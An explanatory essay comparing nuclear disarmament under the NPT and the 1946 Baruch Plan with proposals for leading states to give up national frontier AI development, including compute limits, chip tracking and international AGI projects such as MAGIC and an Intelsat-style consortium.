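# Giving up national frontier AI: what would correspond to nuclear disarmament

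## What disarmament would mean for a state that leads in AI

Nuclear disarmament is the reduction and eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. The main legal promise to pursue it is in Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate disarmament. The others promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and kept their right to civilian nuclear energy.

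No treaty on artificial intelligence contains a promise like the one the five nuclear-weapon states made, and governments are some way from writing one. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that many international conversations in 2025 were still exploratory, with states trying to agree on terms and list their concerns. A few states, chiefly the United States and China, lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Disarmament would require those states to give up that capability. The steps they would have to take are much less clear than those for a bomb, which technicians can take apart.

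### The promise in Article VI

Article VI is a single sentence, and the full text is in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. It breaks down as follows:

- "Each of the Parties to the Treaty" takes on the duty, so it binds all members, although only five of them have arsenals to give up.
- The duty is "to pursue negotiations in good faith". The subject of the negotiations is "effective measures", a phrase that the treaty leaves undefined.
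- Some of those measures must concern "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date". No other part of the article has even this loose a time limit.
- Others must concern "nuclear disarmament", with no numbers, stages or final date.
- The parties must also negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which covers all kinds of weapons, under "strict and effective international control".

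The legal scholar Marco Roscini considers this perhaps the most ambiguous provision in the treaty. In *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty* (2015), he reads the three subjects as separate duties with no fixed order, so a nuclear-weapon state cannot postpone nuclear disarmament until the world has agreed to give up every other weapon. He accepts unilateral steps as well as treaties as "effective measures". In 2000 the members agreed on 13 practical steps that might have clarified the phrase, but the United States later withdrew its support for them. The preamble comes closest to describing the goal. In it, the parties look forward to ending manufacture, liquidating existing stockpiles, and removing the weapons and their means of delivery from national arsenals.

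In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges could not settle the case of a state fighting for its survival, but they agreed unanimously on what Article VI requires. The International Court of Justice (1996) held that the article goes beyond a duty to behave in a certain way and contains "an obligation to achieve a precise result", namely nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. The operative paragraph, reprinted in the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), describes a duty both to pursue the negotiations and to conclude them. It also attaches strict and effective international control to nuclear disarmament itself, whereas Article VI applies those words to the treaty on general disarmament.

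An advisory opinion gives legal advice to a UN body and does not settle a dispute between states. Roscini thinks the advice was wrong on this point. The ordinary meaning of "pursue negotiations" does not include finishing them, and no single state can make a negotiation succeed. Article III, which requires the non-nuclear members to conclude inspection agreements, is far more specific, so the drafters knew how to require a result when they wanted one. The drafting history also supports his reading, since the two superpowers accepted Article VI because it did not commit them to a finished disarmament treaty. On his reading, a state still has a real duty, which it breaks by stalling, by breaking off talks without good reason, or by insisting on its own position without considering any change to it.

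Roscini's reading seems to fit the wording better. If leading AI states signed a clause worded like Article VI and his reading prevailed, they could comply for decades by negotiating seriously, without giving anything up. Only on the Court's reading would anyone need to know which act counts as the result. On Roscini's view, the duty would also bind only the treaty's members. According to the summary of his declaration in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, believed that the duty to disarm had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. Roscini rejects this because the practice of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, all nuclear-armed and outside the treaty, contradicts it.

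### Warheads since the 1980s

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The latest estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is 12,187 in January 2026, about 83 per cent fewer. Kristensen and colleagues date the overwhelming majority of that fall to the 1990s.

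The total number of warheads is still falling, but the number in military stockpiles, available for use, has risen every year since its low of 9,272 in 2017, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Stockpiles hold about 9,745 of the 12,187 warheads, and the other 2,442 are retired and awaiting dismantlement. In *World nuclear forces*, the SIPRI chapter behind the latest count, Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain that the total is falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired, and that new warheads may soon enter stockpiles faster than old ones leave. All nine nuclear-armed states continued to modernise their forces in 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

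In May 2026 the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. A dispute over Iran prevented agreement, but *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reported that the five nuclear-weapon states had already worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. There have been very large reductions in nuclear weapons in the more than half a century since Article VI came into force, but none of the five states has given up its arsenal.

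### What each kind of state holds

An AI model is essentially a very large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers in that function, which are set by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of data and adjust the weights a little at each step to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question, and takes far less computing power than training.

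Compute means the specialised chips, and the operations they perform, used to train and run AI models. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a training run's size. That total is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

For illustration, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Half as many chips would take 200 days. A count of a state's chips therefore gives an upper limit on how much training it can do in a year, but does not show whether it is training anything.

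| Nuclear-armed state | State that leads in AI | Where the match is good | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Model weights | Both are the finished product | Anyone with access can copy weights |
| Fissile material (plutonium, highly enriched uranium) | AI chips | Both are scarce, physical and countable | The same chips serve civilian users |
| Missiles, bombers, submarines | Networks and software that carry a model to its users | Both turn a capability into an effect | The AI side is ordinary civilian infrastructure |
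| Reactors, enrichment and assembly plants | Data centres and chip factories | Both are large and hard to hide | The key factories may lie in another country |
| Weapon design knowledge | Code, algorithms and skilled people | Nobody can dismantle either | AI methods keep lowering the compute required |
| No close counterpart | Training data | None | Much of it comes from public sources |

The first row of the table causes the most trouble because model weights can be copied. Dismantling a warhead leaves one fewer, but erasing one copy of a model's weights can leave others that work just as well, and an inspector who watches the erasure learns nothing about them. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) makes the broader point that nuclear weapons are hard to replicate with any sophistication, while many AI technologies are easy to replicate once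 someone has done the costly innovation. Weights are easier to disarm in one respect, because they do nothing without chips, whereas a warhead carries its own energy.

AI chips are the best match in the table. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants a treaty to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) estimates that about three factories in the world make the central component of all AI chips, but warns that this is hard to confirm. One widely used chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. McNamara likewise thinks governments could track the chips that train AI models much as they track weapons-grade uranium or plutonium.

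The next step, separating permitted from prohibited uses, resembles nuclear disarmament less. Inspectors can tell uranium for a power station from uranium for a bomb by measuring how enriched it is. They can't sort chips this way, because the same chip can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Scher describes one possible way to separate the two uses. In a large training run, groups of chips work on different portions of the data and must exchange what they have learned at every step, which requires very fast connections between the groups. Answering customers' questions, known as inference, needs much less communication. If inspectors capped the speed of the connections, the chips could still serve customers but would be very inefficient at large-scale training. Scher regards this research as early, and better methods of training across slow connections could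 defeat the cap.

Delivery systems were important in nuclear arms control because satellites and visiting inspectors could count them. A frontier model reaches its users over ordinary networks, inside software that offices and hospitals use for everyday work. A state could scrap its missiles without affecting its economy, but AI has no separate delivery system to scrap.

Nuclear weapons plants are a better match, at least for data centres, which companies often announce publicly. They are a weaker match for chip production, because a state that closed its own data centres would not close the factories that make new chips, and it might not control those factories if it later wanted to rebuild. Scher lists the American firm Nvidia as the designer of many of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC as the manufacturer of many of them, and the Dutch firm ASML as the maker of key machines for the factories.

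In both nuclear weapons and AI, knowledge remains after everything physical has gone. Some of it is in documents and code, and some is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn through practice and from one another and that documents do not fully capture. AI is further complicated by algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that lower the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that a treaty limit set in compute would need updating for this reason. Better bomb design can also save plutonium, but only within limits set by physics. If a disarmed AI state's researchers kept publishing, the state would need fewer chips each year to return to its old level of capability.

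Two differences apply to every row of the table. The first is ownership. Governments develop nuclear weapons and keep them under lock and key, as McNamara puts it, while private firms drive AI development. A government that signed an AI version of Article VI would be promising to give up things it mostly does not own, so it would have to buy them, ban them or take them. Baker is less troubled by this, since nuclear verification also had to restrict companies and account for dual-use items across whole countries. That precedent answers the worry about inspection but not the worry about losing civilian benefits, because the NPT lets every state keep its nuclear power stations.

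The other difference from nuclear disarmament, and probably the larger one, is that a state could not easily give up dangerous AI without also giving up useful AI. Article IV of the NPT protects peaceful uses, and that bargain works because a reactor and a warhead are different objects. With AI, as Scher observes, greater usefulness and greater danger tend to come in the same system. A state that gave up its most capable models would also take them away from its banks, laboratories and software firms. It could keep weaker models, but someone would have to decide how weak they must be.

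Even deciding who must disarm is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The AI frontier moves, so a state that leads when it signs may be second a year later.

### What disarmament is not

Three other policies often travel with disarmament, and the NPT contains a version of each.

A freeze stops capability at its present level, which corresponds roughly to the words in Article VI about ending the arms race. Scher's proposed treaty would ban large training runs and much AI research but, so long as nobody has yet trained a dangerous model, would let existing models keep running. The leading states would therefore keep their lead. Going below a level already reached is called rollback. Lawyers disagree on whether limits that leave an arsenal in place count towards Article VI at all. Roscini argues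 that they do if they are a first step, taken in good faith, towards elimination, but not if a state uses them to put elimination off. The same distinction seems right for a freeze on AI.

Export controls keep a technology from other states without reducing the holder's own stock. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer weapons, and Article III restricts sales of nuclear material to states whose facilities are not under inspection. A ban on selling advanced AI chips abroad is comparable. Whatever its merits, such a ban protects the state's lead in AI, which disarmament would end.

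Sharing benefits lets others use a technology without controlling it. Articles IV and V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise non-nuclear members access to peaceful nuclear technology. The AI counterpart would be cheap or free access to a leading state's models over the internet. The weights and chips would stay where they were, and the provider could cut off access.

Internationalization means moving a capability from national ownership and control to a body that several states govern together. It is harder to classify as disarmament because the capability survives, but there is old authority for doing so. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, asked for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons "from national armaments", and the NPT's preamble refers to national arsenals. Neither phrase rules out an international owner, which the United States proposed for atomic energy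 later in 1946 in the Baruch Plan.

### Four tests

An act that claims to be AI disarmament can be put to four tests.

1. Is the capability gone? The question concerns the state as a whole. Erasing one file or closing one building settles little if the state can do the same thing elsewhere the next morning.
2. How long would it take to regain? This is the rebuild time, the time a state would need to regain a capability it had given up. A short one means that other states are relying on the disarmed state's continued goodwill.
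3. Does the gap between leading and other states close? An act can reduce the danger to everyone and leave the ranking as it was, or it can even out the ranking without removing any danger.
4. Can others check? Inspectors have to confirm what a state declares and also find what it hides. Baker's history of nuclear inspections suggests that the hidden part is harder. An early inspection system built around declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon in spite of it.

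Dismantling a warhead, the standard act of nuclear disarmament, does less well on these tests than one might expect, because the state keeps its capability after the individual weapon is gone. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it also stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores, and perhaps up to 4,000 of the second-stage assemblies that give a thermonuclear weapon most of its force, all from warheads it has already dismantled.

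The rebuild time depends largely on those stores. A state that has kept the cores can skip producing plutonium, which requires reactors and chemical plants, and go straight to refurbishing and assembly. Dismantlement adds much more to the rebuild time if the state also disposes of the material.

The dismantling now under way hardly changes the gap between states, because the warheads going to the plants are retired and had already left the usable stockpile. If the United States dismantled all of its estimated 1,342 retired warheads, it would still have about six times as many usable warheads as China, which has about 620, and the states with none would be in the same position as before.

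Checking has worked for nuclear weapons that are ready to use, but not for the dismantling of warheads. Under the strongest US–Russian treaties, each side declared its ready-to-use weapons and inspected the other's, and Baker knows of no major violation that those systems missed. The systems concentrated on ready-to-use weapons, which did not include warheads sent to dismantling plants. Outsiders can only estimate that Russia, which has the world's largest inventory, dismantles between 50 and 200 warheads a year.

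## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered to give them up if every state, itself included, placed the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI and describes it as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

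The offer grew out of a November 1945 declaration in which the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accepted that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created the next month, and the US government needed a proposal to put before it. The Secretary of State, James Byrnes, gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The consultants worked for more than seven weeks, visited the bomb plants, and on 16 March 1946 signed what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal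 report.

### Why inspection alone would fail

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the plan they had started with, which was the obvious one at the time. States would have promised not to make bombs, and international inspectors would have checked that they kept the promise. Producing atomic power and making bombs require the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors for most of the process, so inspectors would have had to work out what the owners of lawful plants meant to do with the dangerous material they made. The report cites an estimate that a single plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as accounts and instruments.

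The consultants thought the human difficulties were even worse than the technical ones. Good scientists would not want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith. Every country would resent foreigners questioning its citizens and looking into its industrial secrets, and the consultants expected Americans to resent it as much as anyone. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the people they were inspecting, and could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

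The consultants' main objection was that state-run plants would create rivalry. Each state would suspect the others of preparing to convert their plants to weapons use, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. Inspectors would then have to prevent secret programmes under a system that kept giving states reasons to start them. The consultants still wanted inspectors, but under rules that made the inspectors' work much simpler.

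### What the international authority would own

The consultants' solution depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Because uranium occurs in high concentrations only under special geological conditions and had little commercial use in 1946, an international body could take control of the whole supply without disrupting much of the world's industry.

Under the plan, only this body, the Atomic Development Authority, could lawfully mine uranium. A mine opened by anyone else would be illegal whatever its owner planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would not have to prove a motive. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light", and they applied the same reasoning to every later step on the way to a bomb. The Authority, an agency of the United Nations, would have a monopoly of four activities:

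- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium, which can be turned into an explosive if some uranium is available to start the process
- enriching uranium
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

Although the plan aimed to abolish atomic weapons, the Authority would do weapons research itself. The consultants thought it had to know more than anyone who might try to evade it. They also expected new discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous work, and thought only an organisation at the forefront of the field could redraw it.

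States and companies could do everything else under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors, and eventually building power stations that burned fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority's own reactors, which made the fuel, would have to generate about one kilowatt for each kilowatt from these stations, so roughly half of all atomic power would stay in international hands. Much of the inspection would happen during other work, since an engineer helping with a licensed reactor would also see how its owners were using it. If the Authority suspected a secret site elsewhere, it could put its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state concerned to let inspectors in.

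### Spreading the plants among countries

At the time, all the important plants were in the United States. Other countries had to either trust American intentions or start secret programmes. The consultants wanted the Authority to build plants and keep stockpiles in several countries to create a strategic balance among them.

Barnard and colleagues accepted that the Authority could not defend these sites, because the country around a plant could always overpower its guards and a United Nations force would be little more than a token. For protection, the plan relied on similar plants in other countries. If one state seized the plant on its territory, everybody would know at once, and the others could use the plants within their own borders to start making weapons too. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as it sensibly could and design its plants to be hard to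 misuse.

The warning a plant seizure would give depended on how long the state would then need to make a bomb. The US delegate, Bernard Baruch, later estimated in a speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) that a state starting from nothing might need several years, while one that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

A drawback of the plan was that putting a plant in a country that had none would cut the time it needed to make a bomb from years to about a year. In exchange, every state would see an attempt to make a bomb begin, and no state would have a long head start. The United States would lose its lead, but the capability would survive, and several countries could turn it back into weapons at about the same speed.

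### The mistaken hope for denatured fuel

Much of the plan's room for private industry depended on denaturing, which meant mixing enriched uranium or plutonium with a substance that made it unsuitable for bombs but left it usable as reactor fuel. The consultants said that removing this substance would take complex plants and considerable skill. They thought a state that diverted the fuel from one licensed power station might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

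The Acheson-Lilienthal report did warn that better bomb designs might one day make denatured material usable in weapons. Questions about the idea arose soon after the report came out on 28 March. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, called leading scientists together to review how much safety denaturing offered, according to a Department of State press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). In June Baruch told the UN commission that the public seemed to have overestimated that safety. Zaidi and Dafoe write that fissile material that cannot be used for weapons is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was.

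The mistake meant that the Authority would have had to own or closely supervise far more of the industry than the report suggested. The consultants considered any installation dangerous if it used large amounts of material that had not been denatured. Without denaturing, the licensed power stations would have fallen into that category.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman appointed Baruch, a financier, in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch presented the American proposal to the UN commission on 14 June. He kept the Authority, its monopoly of weapons research and the distribution of plants among countries, but made changes that Zaidi and Dafoe describe as more hawkish and favourable to business.

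The consultants wanted the Authority to own or lease every useful uranium deposit and do all the mining. Baruch asked only that the raw materials come under the Authority's "dominion", with the form of control depending on the deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this change as moving mining and refining to private companies.

Baruch also added penalties, which states would agree on in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto enforcement, and he insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke this agreement.

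Several American critics, including Acheson, thought this demand achieved little. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out in September 1946 that if one state violated the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by declaring war. This seems right, since a Security Council vote would not decide what happened after a great power broke its promise. Yet Baruch had publicly emphasized removing the veto so much that he may have left himself little room to compromise.

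Baruch's most important change was to the timing. The consultants had said that the Authority must start with raw materials but that states could negotiate most of the remaining schedule. Their plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start, as a letter from Acheson's committee stated. Baruch set a condition. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge only once a system of control was working and punishments were in place.

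### Ban first or control first

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) proposed a ban on making or using atomic weapons. States would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws with severe penalties within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a contemporary newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. Zaidi and Dafoe add that two UN committees would organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

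Gromyko argued that if all states agreed to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, none of them had a reason to keep stockpiling bombs. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation between nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial weapons in 1925, and that the major states had gone on to build up large stocks anyway, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*.

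Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons. They disagreed about who should take a risk first.

| Step | Risk for the United States | Risk for the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **American order** | | |
| Talks and a signed charter | Releasing theory that might save a rival up to a year | Losing its veto over punishment |
| Survey of uranium and thorium | Little, because it kept its bombs and plants | Revealing its resources and getting nothing in return yet |
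| Authority takes over existing plants and builds others abroad | Losing sole possession of plants and know-how | Admitting foreign staff while American bombs remained |
| Disposal of American bombs | Losing the last of its lead | Finding that the United States never judged the controls good enough |
| **Soviet order** | | |
| Destruction of bombs within three months | Losing its counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe | None, as it had no bombs |
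| National penal laws within six months | Relying on Soviet courts to punish Soviet officials | Relying on American courts in the same way |
| UN committees begin work | Soviet veto of any sanction | American plants and skills still intact |

Wallace saw the problem with the order of steps in the American plan. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Soviet Union could not have taken back information once it had disclosed it, whereas the United States could have stopped at an early stage and kept its bombs and factories. Zaidi and Dafoe say this ability to stop can be thought of as a hidden American veto.

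The Soviet order had the opposite fault, although the United States would have given up less than the argument at the time suggested. The American stockpile was small, with fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947, and the draft would have left the factories and the people who ran them in place. If a state that seized a plant could make a bomb in a year, the Americans could presumably have made one faster. The greater danger for Washington was that it would have had no good way to detect a Soviet bomb project, and Stalin's government had accelerated one after Hiroshima.

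The steps could have overlapped. The plan that the State Department drew up in December 1945 and presented in Moscow allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Overlap would have reduced how much either side had to risk at one time. But Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper obstacle that no schedule could remove. Controls open enough to assure the United States that the Soviet Union had no secret project would probably have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival.

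### The vote and the collapse

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the essential principles of the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to a US government chronology in the archive of ICAAD, an advocacy organisation. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Poland also abstained. The vote achieved little, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and the commission's report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

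The talks went on for years without progress. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer, who had done much to shape the original plan, was asking the American delegate to withdraw from them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. After more than three years of discussion, a speaker in the UN General Assembly was still contrasting an enforced ban with the Soviet proposal, which he said had no effective means of enforcement. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

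American estimates of how long the monopoly would last varied widely. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves usually said twenty, partly because he was counting on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and he persuaded Truman that the monopoly would last. Officials who accepted his estimate had little reason to give anything up in 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the first American test.

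### Whether the offer was sincere

Historians disagree about how sincere Washington's offer was. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the five consultants believed their plan could work. *The Baruch Plan*, a later study for the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, was introduced as the record of "an early, serious attempt" at control.

The doubts mostly concern Baruch and Truman. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch deliberately designed his plan as propaganda. They themselves favour a mixture of motives, relying largely on the historian Gregg Herken. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, he may have wanted to protect private industry, and he wanted the United States to be safe if the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe say historians largely agree that he and his team preferred having no deal, which would leave the United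 States dominant for decades, to making more concessions. Truman was interested enough to let officials prepare an offer, but he lost interest by mid-1946 as relations with Moscow worsened.

Soviet intentions are similarly in doubt. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet government put forward Gromyko's draft as propaganda, without expecting anyone to accept it. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

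Whether the United States was sincere about giving up its bombs may matter less than it seems. A sincere government would still have wanted to check the controls first, so in the early stages it would have acted the same way as a government that was bluffing. Soviet leaders could not have told the difference until the end, by which time they would have given up their own secrets.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, and that better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. They also find that a radical proposal can become official policy when a new technology is frightening enough. Some supporters of international control were officials mainly concerned with national power, who had the influence to make it official policy but quickly abandoned it when circumstances changed. Secrecy made things worse because it let Groves win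 arguments by telling his opponents that they did not know the facts.

### What carries over to AI

The consultants' reasoning about inspection applies well to AI. Chips, like reactors, have both permitted and prohibited uses, so a rule against the activity is easier to enforce than a rule against bad intentions. For AI, the rule might be that only an international body may carry out training runs above a certain number of FLOP. The argument that the controller must know as much as the people it controls also applies. But an authority that had to stay ahead of everyone else would need to keep building frontier AI, so the capability would continue to grow under international ownership.

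Chips are a weaker match for the raw material, uranium. Both come from very few sources, but uranium had few users in 1946, while businesses everywhere already rely on AI chips. A body that owned all the large collections of these chips would be running a big part of the ordinary economy. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise think that controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupted industry relatively little.

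A state that seized one of the Authority's reactors would still have needed perhaps a year to make a bomb, whereas a state that seized a data centre and copied the model weights could use the model immediately. Spreading data centres between countries might still prevent one state from gaining a monopoly, but the others would have much less time to react to a seizure.

Frontier AI also has more holders than the bomb did in 1946, when one government owned the bombs and the factories and could offer them all in a single speech. Several companies in more than one country now build frontier models, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect private firms to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. Having several holders could help, though, because the United States and China each have models and chips they could give up in matching steps, whereas the Soviet Union had only information to trade. It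 is still unclear who would move first.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI campaigns today for a version of the 1946 plan, while ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues more cautiously that lessons from the plan should shape international proposals on AI. Current designs for a joint AI project borrow the plan's central idea of a single international developer. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial measures, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957. The history fits that view, but it is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome.

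## Handing frontier development to a single international project

Under modern successors to the 1946 plan, one project overseen by several governments would replace national companies and programmes in building the most capable AI systems. Most of these proposals are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do.

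A leading state that joined would give up its separate national programme. Three things would have to move or change hands:

- Staff. A government can't ship researchers abroad like machines, so either a new institute has to recruit them or the project has to hire the companies they already work for.
- Model weights. The project would own the weights it trained. The weights that companies already hold are a harder problem, because a company that hands over a copy can keep the original.
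- Chips. These can stay in their present data centres if the project takes control of them, although the host government could then take them back.

The state would also have to ban frontier training outside the project. Otherwise, it would only gain a share in a second programme. The designs differ mainly in how strict the ban is, who holds the votes and who pays.

### A world monopoly with a safety mandate

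*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to train advanced models. Its member states would ban every other training run above a fixed amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

That limit is very low. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the limit. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the limit in about 28 hours. The ban would therefore prohibit training runs of a size that at least one company had already completed. But Hausenloy and colleagues set no rule for the trained models that companies already hold, so companies could presumably keep running them.

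Governments would enforce the ban through cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons, and the proposal would rely on this at first instead of a new monitoring system within each country. This looks too optimistic, because some of the largest providers also train frontier models and would be policing themselves. Later, member states would also monitor chips, for example through a directory of their owners, and would refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out.

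MAGIC's main task would be to build advanced AI as safely as possible, even if that slowed the work. Its researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and redesign them until they could prove them safe. Only then would they move on to slightly more capable models. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, for example in medicine, and general-purpose systems would come later.

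A monopoly would ease the pressure on MAGIC to keep building more capable systems, since without lawful rivals it could keep its lead without advancing. Algorithmic progress would erode that lead, so Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time. They also accept that MAGIC's own safety research could be dangerous. If its researchers found a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, someone could apply the method to the largest models and make them much stronger. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

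The staff would work in a neutral country such as Singapore, at one of the most secure sites in the world, with no internet connection. They would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. After leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere. Few other proposals have any rule about the knowledge in people's heads. The alternative would be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be easier to staff but harder to secure.

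The United States and China could sponsor MAGIC, and any state could join and share the benefits. The proposal includes no voting rule or budget, and it deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to any of it. It suggests that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home, then build a treaty and the project on those bans. The leading state would therefore stop its large training runs before it had a share in the project, which is closer to the Soviet order of 1946, with the ban first, than to the American one.

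### Membership and terms in "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill that includes a draft treaty. He calls it a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He bases the design on Intelsat, the international organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites.

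The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes many of those chips, but MacAskill would leave it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to take part. He assumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, but China could buy into the project later, like any other state.

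The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AI instead of building it itself. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford. Staff could therefore stay with their current employers. The project would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

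Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to show that the model was not learning to automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's and fifty times the compute used for GPT-4, so national companies could keep building quite powerful models.

States that did not join would have a choice. If they verifiably stayed below the threshold and did not attack members, they would be "in good standing" and would receive:

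- cheap but restricted access to the project's models
- the right to trade in products made with AI
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty
- a share of the profits

Other states would lose all AI-related trade. The offer resembles the NPT's bargain with non-nuclear states.

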